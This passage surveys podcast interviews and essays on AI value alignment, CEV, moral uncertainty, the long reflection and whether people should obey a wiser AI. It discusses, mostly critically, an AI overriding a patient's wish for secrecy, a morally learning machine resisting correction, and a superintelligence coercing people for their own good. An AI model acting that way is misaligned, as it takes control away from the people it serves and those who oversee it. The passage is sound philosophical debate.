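In the Future of Life Institute conversation with Tomasik, Pearce asked what CEV could mean for all the world's football supporters, whose wishes nobody can reconcile. But CEV doesn't have to satisfy everyone. Yudkowsky's AI could leave the results alone, and the supporters might all agree that they want the matches to go on. Pearce's objection is stronger where doing nothing favours one side. If humanity's improved selves were evenly split over whether to abolish factory farming, an AI that did nothing would give the farms' defenders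 what they wanted.

Pearce would rather raise everyone's normal level of happiness through biotechnology, so that even the losing side feels good. Tomasik thought this might ease some conflicts, but he expected that some people would always want as much power as they could get.

Tomasik's own objection was that CEV is "really a class of algorithms", whose results depend on how the designers set it up. People's moral views tend to harden with age. Someone who encounters utilitarianism when young may become a utilitarian for life, but might have settled on an ethics of duty if they had encountered that first. A machine predicting how people would think has to present the arguments in some order, and that order could change the answer.

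Yudkowsky had similarly admitted fourteen years earlier that the programmers have to choose a starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different stable results. This didn't worry him much as long as humanity ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But people disagree about what makes a place nice to live in, which is part of what CEV was supposed to settle.

MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't know much about CEV, and he described it as adding up everyone's idealised preferences. That isn't quite right, since Yudkowsky was looking for agreement rather than a total, but MacAskill's main criticism doesn't depend on this. He thought the idea was under-defined because nobody has said how to idealise a person whose preferences are incomplete and probably circular, as he thought his own were. He is also sympathetic to hedonism, so he would expect an idealised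 friend to want the best possible experiences, while the friend might expect to want knowledge for its own sake. A programmer would have to take a side in that dispute, or find a way to leave it open, before the machine could start.

Tomasik still thought CEV was a reasonable goal, because it might stop people from fighting over what AI should do. Given complete control, he would have preferred an AI that followed his own values.

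### Fair procedures for people who disagree

Some people hope to avoid these difficulties by finding the true moral theory, perhaps after a long reflection, and building it into AI. Gabriel cites Perry's interview with MacAskill as a source for that hope. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true theory, and had good reason to believe it, would have no right to impose it on everyone else through a powerful technology.

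Gabriel relies on what Rawls called reasonable pluralism. People who are free to think for themselves reach different reasonable views about how to live, and evidence and argument will not resolve all their disagreements. Whoever had the true theory would therefore have to force it on some people, which Gabriel calls domination. He asked Perry to consider that somebody alive today may already have the true theory and that we may be the ones rejecting it. We would still want a say in how a powerful AI treated us.

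Gabriel suggests three ways in which people might choose principles for AI without first agreeing about morality:

- They could start from human rights. Some people support these because they think life is sacred, others because rights protect welfare, and they can agree on the right without agreeing on the reason. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open. Rights to goods such as healthcare give designers more guidance but have less support.
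- They could ask what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their wealth or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that they would want safety and probably some human control, and that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.
- They could debate and vote on a constitution for AI. This would give its principles a legitimacy that the thought experiment cannot, because real people would have approved them. But they would first have to agree on who votes and how, and the voting paradoxes could return.

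He did not think a worldwide agreement already existed. His paper discusses a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, such as transparency and fairness. They differed over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

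In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry raised the harder case of religious fundamentalists, who might think that building such an AI is playing God and that nobody should do it. Gabriel admitted that this challenged his argument. He said that some people will not compromise and that others might have to impose their values on them. He suspected that his approach itself depends on a moral claim, that people are entitled not to be dominated as long as they are willing not to dominate others.

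That claim justifies overruling someone who wants to rule everyone else, but it doesn't obviously justify overruling Perry's fundamentalists, who may only want to stop a machine from being built. Gabriel can say that one group shouldn't have a veto over a technology that could help everyone else, but the group could answer that they will have to live with the machine too. His approach still requires much less agreement than a complete moral theory would, although it doesn't guarantee that nobody will be dominated.

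How engineers build a machine may also limit which values people can choose for it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Gabriel thought this resembled utilitarianism, and that it might be hard to make such a program respect rights that no amount of benefit can override. Perry wondered whether a machine that maximised happiness would discover that respecting rights usually makes people happier. Gabriel doubted that it would come to respect rights in this strict sense. A machine that respects rights only because doing so usually makes people happier will violate them when that would make people happier instead.

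Tomasik would probably have thought all of these procedures optimistic, because he expected economic and political power to decide most of what happens. He told the Future of Life Institute that the most likely result was something like a "power-weighted democracy", in which different groups compromise but the powerful have more influence. He pointed out that governments developed nuclear weapons even though almost everybody wishes they hadn't. This is a good example of how widely shared wishes can fail to control a technology when countries are competing.

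Perry raised much the same worry with Gabriel two years later. Gabriel replied that a difficult world is no reason to lower one's ideals, especially when designers will be working on AI for decades and need something to aim at. Gabriel and Tomasik can both be right, because Gabriel was describing what ought to happen and Tomasik what probably will. Tomasik also thought people could push the outcome slightly towards reflection and cooperation. But if Tomasik is right about power, a fair procedure will make little difference unless powerful governments and companies have some reason to accept its results.

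### Machines that learn as children do

Railton wants machines to learn to notice what matters morally, much as children do, rather than have people choose all of the machines' values in advance. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he described how children of three or four respond to a substitute teacher. They will raise their hands before speaking if the teacher says that is the rule in this classroom, but if told to jab the child next to them with a pencil before speaking, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. Nobody rewards them for refusing. Railton concluded that even young children can tell a convention from a moral matter, and that they don't learn this just by taking orders.

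He thinks machines could learn something similar, because anyone who has to cooperate with others does better by understanding who is helpful, who is trustworthy and who might get hurt. This plausibly explains how a machine might come to understand morality. But the machine might, like Tomasik's psychopath, understand people without caring about them.

As an example of such a machine, Railton described a system that looks after an elderly person. One of the patient's vital signs shows a problem, and the patient doesn't want the doctor to know. Railton hoped the system would consider whether keeping the secret is really in the patient's interest, rather than simply obey. He accepted that it might get this wrong.

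This case is harder than the pencil one because the care system would be overruling the person it is there to help, while the child who refuses to jab a classmate is protecting someone else. Adults are usually entitled to keep their medical problems to themselves, even when that is unwise. A system that had learned morality well might try to persuade the patient first, and tell the doctor only if the patient were confused or in serious danger.

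Perry called moral learning "double-edged". A machine that can disagree with people might correct their moral mistakes, but if its own learning had gone wrong, it could act on its mistakes and resist correction. He asked how Railton would balance the benefit against the risk, and Railton said he wished he had an answer. Children get things wrong too, but they are small and adults can usually stop them.

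Railton replied that obedience is dangerous too, because a machine that never refuses will also obey people who mean harm. He thought it was too late to keep AI away from such people, and he saw no better defence than capable machines with some moral judgement of their own, working alongside people who could trust them. This is a good reason not to build machines that will do anything they are told. But malicious people can leave moral judgement out of their own machines, so the machines Railton wanted would have to be powerful enough to compete with those. That power would also let them do more damage if they had learned to judge badly.

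## Acting while unsure about ethics, and what future to aim for

Anyone who gives a machine moral judgement has to do so while unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill wrote his doctoral thesis on how to act with that uncertainty. People unsure about ordinary facts can weigh each possible result by how likely it is, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to know whether the same method works for ethics.

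MacAskill prefers to state credences rather than call himself a realist or a nihilist. In 2018 he gave about half his credence to error theory, and among the alternatives he favoured the realism about pain that he defended to Perry. He gave somewhat less credence to subjectivism, the view that what you ought to do depends on what you want or would want if better informed, and to non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes emotivism. He warned Perry not to take much comfort from this, because any given philosopher is probably wrong.

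### If nothing matters

MacAskill thinks people can take error theory seriously and still ignore it when they decide what to do. If nothing matters, no choice is a mistake, so nobody loses anything by acting as though some things do.

Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone can spend £100 on painkillers for a stranger or burn the money.

| | Value if some things matter | Value if nothing matters |
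|---|---|---|
| Buy painkillers | 10 | 0 |
| Burn the money | 0 | 0 |

If the credence in each column is 50 per cent, buying the painkillers has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and burning the money has an expected value of 0. If the credence in error theory rises to 99 per cent, the expected values are 0.1 and 0. The gap shrinks as doubt grows, but buying the painkillers still has the higher expected value for anyone who is less than certain that nothing matters.

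The zeros in the right-hand column are questionable. Two acts that both have a value of zero are equally good. But under error theory, every positive claim about value is false, and "these acts are equally good" looks like such a claim. An error theorist should probably leave the column blank, which would leave no number to average with the 10.

MacAskill could reply by dropping the column and comparing the acts only on the views that give some guidance. The painkillers still win, by 10 to 0. But this relies on a new principle, that a view which gives no guidance should not affect a decision. The principle is sensible, although if error theory is true, it is false, like every other claim about how to decide. So the argument shows only that buying the painkillers is the better bet if there is a reason to do one thing or the other. MacAskill seemed content with that, since he thought it gave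 people "grounds for getting out of bed in the morning".

The argument also depends on MacAskill's broad definition of error theory. Someone who rejects morality but not practical advice may still think he has a good reason to keep the £100, and MacAskill would have to weigh that view against the others. The argument gives no reason to ignore anti-realists like Tomasik, who still have firm views about what to do.

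In their Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked Tomasik and Pearce what they were most unsure about. Tomasik couldn't think of anything that would change his mind about metaethics. He was unsure how much a simple brain matters compared with a complex one, and was willing to let a better-informed future self decide. But if that future self stopped giving priority to extreme suffering, he would consider it a failure to keep his values rather than a discovery. Pearce feared that his whole philosophy might be "disguised autobiography", because pain had been more prominent in his life than pleasure.

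### Comparing moral theories

Even with error theory set aside, the remaining views disagree about what to do, and weighing them requires a common scale. Suppose again that someone could help three strangers by breaking a promise. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which breaking the promise adds 3 units of wellbeing, and 40 per cent in a Kantian view on which it is wrong by some amount *x*. Breaking the promise has the higher expected value if 0.6 × 3 is greater than 0.4*x*, that is, if *x* is less than 4.5. But Kantians don't measure wrongs in units of wellbeing, so she has no way to tell whether *x* is 1 or 1,000.

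MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that this has the same formal structure as comparing how strongly two people want things. He thought the problem was "particularly hard" but solvable in principle, as long as other problems in moral philosophy are.

MacAskill doubted that even a very long period of thought would make people certain of one theory. They might then look for a compromise, or divide their resources in proportion to their confidence in each theory. The woman in the example could give £600 of a £1,000 donation to the cause that utilitarians favour and £400 to the one that Kantians favour, without comparing the two theories. This works well for money, but some choices, such as whether to keep a promise, can't be divided. It also works badly when people who hold one view think that what others do with their share is monstrous. MacAskill wanted to leave the question to people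 with more time to think.

In the meantime, he agreed with the writer Gordon Worley that plans for AI should rest on as few philosophical assumptions as possible. Tomasik similarly advised supporting many approaches to alignment at once, with some extra money for long-term questions that companies were likely to neglect.

### The futures on offer

Pearce wants a civilisation in which nobody suffers against their will. People would still feel better or worse as their circumstances changed, but their worst moments would be better than anyone's best moments today. He told the Future of Life Institute that if human feelings now run from −10 to +10, our descendants' feelings might run from +70 to +100.

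Whether minds could work well without suffering is an open question. In a Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked Sotala whether pain and anger might do something that nothing else could. Sotala described pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow a brain injury, in which people recognise that they are in pain but don't mind it. This is good evidence that pain doesn't always cause suffering, but weaker evidence that a whole mind could work well without suffering. Sotala admitted that he had no rigorous reason for his optimism.

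A classical utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain equally, should think that even Pearce's civilisation wastes most of the universe. Turning all the matter within reach into whatever feels best would produce the most pleasure. Pearce calls this a "utilitronium shockwave", and told Perry he doesn't want one, partly because he doesn't count pleasure and pain equally. He would walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose delights depend on the torment of one child. He also wants people to be able to keep most of their values. In the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Barker and David Pearce on Art, Paradise Engineering, and Existential Hope* (2020), he said that many traditional paradises impose one person's preferences on everybody else.

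The second reason is better. A universe of pure bliss would contain no tormented child, so Omelas is a poor argument against it, although someone who shares Pearce's priorities would feel no duty to create it. Respect for people's values counts against converting the places where they live, but much less against converting empty galaxies. Pearce described a compromise in which people left their own region alone and filled the rest with bliss.

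Tomasik's priority is to prevent futures with vast amounts of suffering. Sotala told Perry that an AI indifferent to suffering might cause such a future by running enormous numbers of worker programs that suffer, or by simulating evolution in enough detail to create conscious animals. The obvious objection to putting the prevention of suffering first is that it seems to favor an empty world, which would contain no suffering. Tomasik replied that people who tried to bring about an empty world would almost certainly fail, and would turn others against the cause of reducing suffering. This is a practical reason not to try, and it leaves open whether an empty world would be bad. Perry objected that an empty world would also contain no happiness, and he thought people had a responsibility to create more happy beings.

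Sotala asked Perry to imagine one galaxy full of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies full of happy people. A classical utilitarian might accept this as better than extinction, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Sotala doubted that philosophers would ever settle such disputes, since the intuitions behind them may come from genes or upbringing. He would rather both sides work on measures that reduce the risk of extinction or of vast suffering without increasing the other. One example is giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal seems to be going wrong. This is probably the most practical suggestion in these interviews, but it doesn't help with the hardest choices. For example, if an untested AI were the only way to prevent extinction, people would still have to decide whether to risk switching it on.

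MacAskill was more ambitious and wanted people to aim for the best possible future rather than settle for a good one. He thought the best future was plausibly "astronomically better" than other extremely good ones, and that a small moral mistake could make people miss it. His example was two kinds of utilitarian, one who wants people to have good experiences and one who wants them to get what they want. They agree about most things today, because getting what you want usually makes your life feel better, but with almost unlimited technology they might want to build completely different worlds.

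He developed this idea in a series of essays seven years later. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argued that making the future go well deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring that humanity survives. He thought the problem was larger and more neglected than survival, though probably harder to make progress on. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another Forethought essay in the series, written with Fin Moorhouse, starts from the claim that few likely futures capture most of the value people could achieve. That doesn't make a great future very unlikely, because people could aim for one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to make them.

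*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online reply, objects that the series models the value of the future by multiplying factors between zero and one, which can never give a negative result. Leaving out negative values is a serious omission if Tomasik and Sotala are right about how easily the future could go badly. People will want to try for the best future if they expect failure to produce a slightly worse one, but may prefer a duller and safer plan if they expect failure to produce a galaxy full of suffering.

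Perry's own hopes were closer to Pearce's and MacAskill's. In his introduction to the Barker episode, he hoped for material abundance, better political systems, an end to global poverty and factory farming, and aligned AI that could end involuntary suffering and help people improve their minds and ethics. He said that humanity will have plenty of time to work these things out if it avoids extinction.

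### The long reflection

MacAskill would use that time in three stages. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then they would build a society that is good at thinking and keeps as many options open as possible, and deal with poverty and other urgent problems along the way. Finally, they would spend a very long time on ethics, perhaps a million years. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI systems might supply new kinds of experience as well as arguments, and that people could hand over some of the judging to them, but only gradually.

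He pointed out that the stars will last for about a hundred trillion years. On that scale, a million-year delay is like 25 seconds in a life of eighty years. If the future could be enormously good or enormously bad, it is worth waiting that long to get it right.

He also considered a quicker method, in which ten billion people could divide up the ten trillion galaxies he thought the universe contained, a thousand each, and then trade. He expected this to turn out pretty well, but if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it. He hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it, and said he would be more doubtful that it existed if they didn't.

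He thought the whole plan was very unlikely to happen. Chance, economics and technology have shaped most of history, and countries rarely cooperate as well as they did to eradicate smallpox. He was most afraid of a sudden leap in AI that left a few people in control, because their personal preferences could then determine the long-run future. Pearce had asked only that people wait "a few centuries" before colonising other solar systems, and Tomasik expected even that to fail.

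By 2025 MacAskill was giving more attention to what happens if people never fully agree. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked how far groups with different moral views could get by compromising and trading. Trade makes agreement less necessary, but it also creates opportunities for threats. Sotala had warned Perry that an AI that didn't care about suffering might create suffering minds to extort an AI that did.

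In Railton's Future of Life Institute interview, Perry described the long reflection and said that people would eventually fill the stars "the way that we see fit". Railton had no objection to the long reflection as far as he understood it, but he wanted "we" to include AI systems. He expected them to have interests of their own and to start from different assumptions, which might let them notice mistakes that every human inquirer makes. Railton gave AI systems a larger part than MacAskill did. They would help most if their assumptions were independent of ours, but a system that learned its ethics from human writing might share many of our mistakes.

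Gabriel was more critical. He told the Future of Life Institute that it might be wrong to make safety the main goal while people are dying of neglected diseases and living in poverty. Perry replied that nobody needs a long reflection to know that poverty is bad. Gabriel wondered what would then be left to reflect on, and Perry gave three questions: whether there is one true moral theory, whether anything matters apart from conscious experience, and whether it would be wrong to put everyone in machines that gave them blissful illusions. Gabriel accepted that these were real questions, but his own concerns were much more immediate.

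Gabriel also doubted that anyone could pause technology for long enough, and Perry agreed that this was unclear. Gabriel said that if the long reflection was really a worldwide conversation about values, people should already be having it.

His most important objection was about how it would end. He imagined philosophers finishing a thousand-year conference, sure of their theory, and meeting reasonable people who still disagreed. He thought the philosophers would have no more right to impose their theory than anyone has today, for the same reasons he opposes domination. He preferred small steps, each open to democratic control, "possibly in perpetuity". MacAskill could answer that his plan doesn't require anyone to impose anything, and that dividing up the galaxies would at least leave dissenters with their share, but somebody would still have to decide what the owners of a galaxy may do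 to the creatures in it.

### Obeying a wiser mind

Perry then questioned whether domination would always be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute interview he suggested that people object to it mainly because humans are so fallible, and those who force others to live a certain way usually don't know what is good for them. But a mind could exist that knew far more than you do about your wellbeing. He imagined a "Dyson sphere brain", a vast computer powered by a whole star, and said he would probably do what it told him. He also had fewer and fewer qualms about such a mind arriving at an early civilisation like ours and telling everyone what to do, as a parent does with a child.

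Gabriel answered that people who consent are probably not being dominated if they have enough information and nobody is coercing them. The difficult case is when you refuse and the brain replies that it doesn't care, because this is in your best interests. Perry said he was defending that.

Gabriel granted that some utilitarians would agree with Perry. But he thought many people value autonomy for its own sake, because people can think freely and make their own decisions. In his view, even an "amazing paternalist" would have to show that it had a legitimate right to rule. Perry replied that a long reflection might settle this sort of question. People might conclude that coercion used to be wrong because nobody knew enough, but made more sense once somebody did. They might also conclude that rights and autonomy had been useful tools for ignorant creatures. Gabriel asked what the extra time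 would add. He said that people who think about something for a thousand years usually become more confident, but may still be unable to justify their view to others who are equally reasonable and informed.

Perry hoped that the problem might never arise, because a good enough argument could convince any mind. Gabriel doubted this because, historically, moral progress has taken much more than argument. If such an argument did exist, though, its supporters could win through the ordinary political process. Perry also worried that technology may make it easy to change people's minds directly and hard to tell persuasion from coercion.

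Perry's willingness to obey the brain himself doesn't count against Gabriel's view, because Perry would be consenting. The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, since parents are supposed to give up their authority as their children grow up. A practical point also favours Gabriel, which is that a civilisation that met the brain couldn't reliably tell a wise mind from a confident tyrant. Perry's best case was a planet of wild animals that spend their lives starving and being eaten. They can't consent to a rescue or refuse one, so Gabriel's test gives little guidance. Gabriel replied only that people might already agree about relieving needless suffering.

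A version of this argument became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited earlier remarks about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of Perry's last guests. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover.

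In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, which is very close to Gabriel's answer to Perry. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

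Amodei's distinction works well for a single car, whose passenger has chosen to get in, but it becomes less clear as AI takes on more tasks. Castro also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep every formal right to refuse an AI's recommendations but lack the information that Gabriel thought real consent requires.
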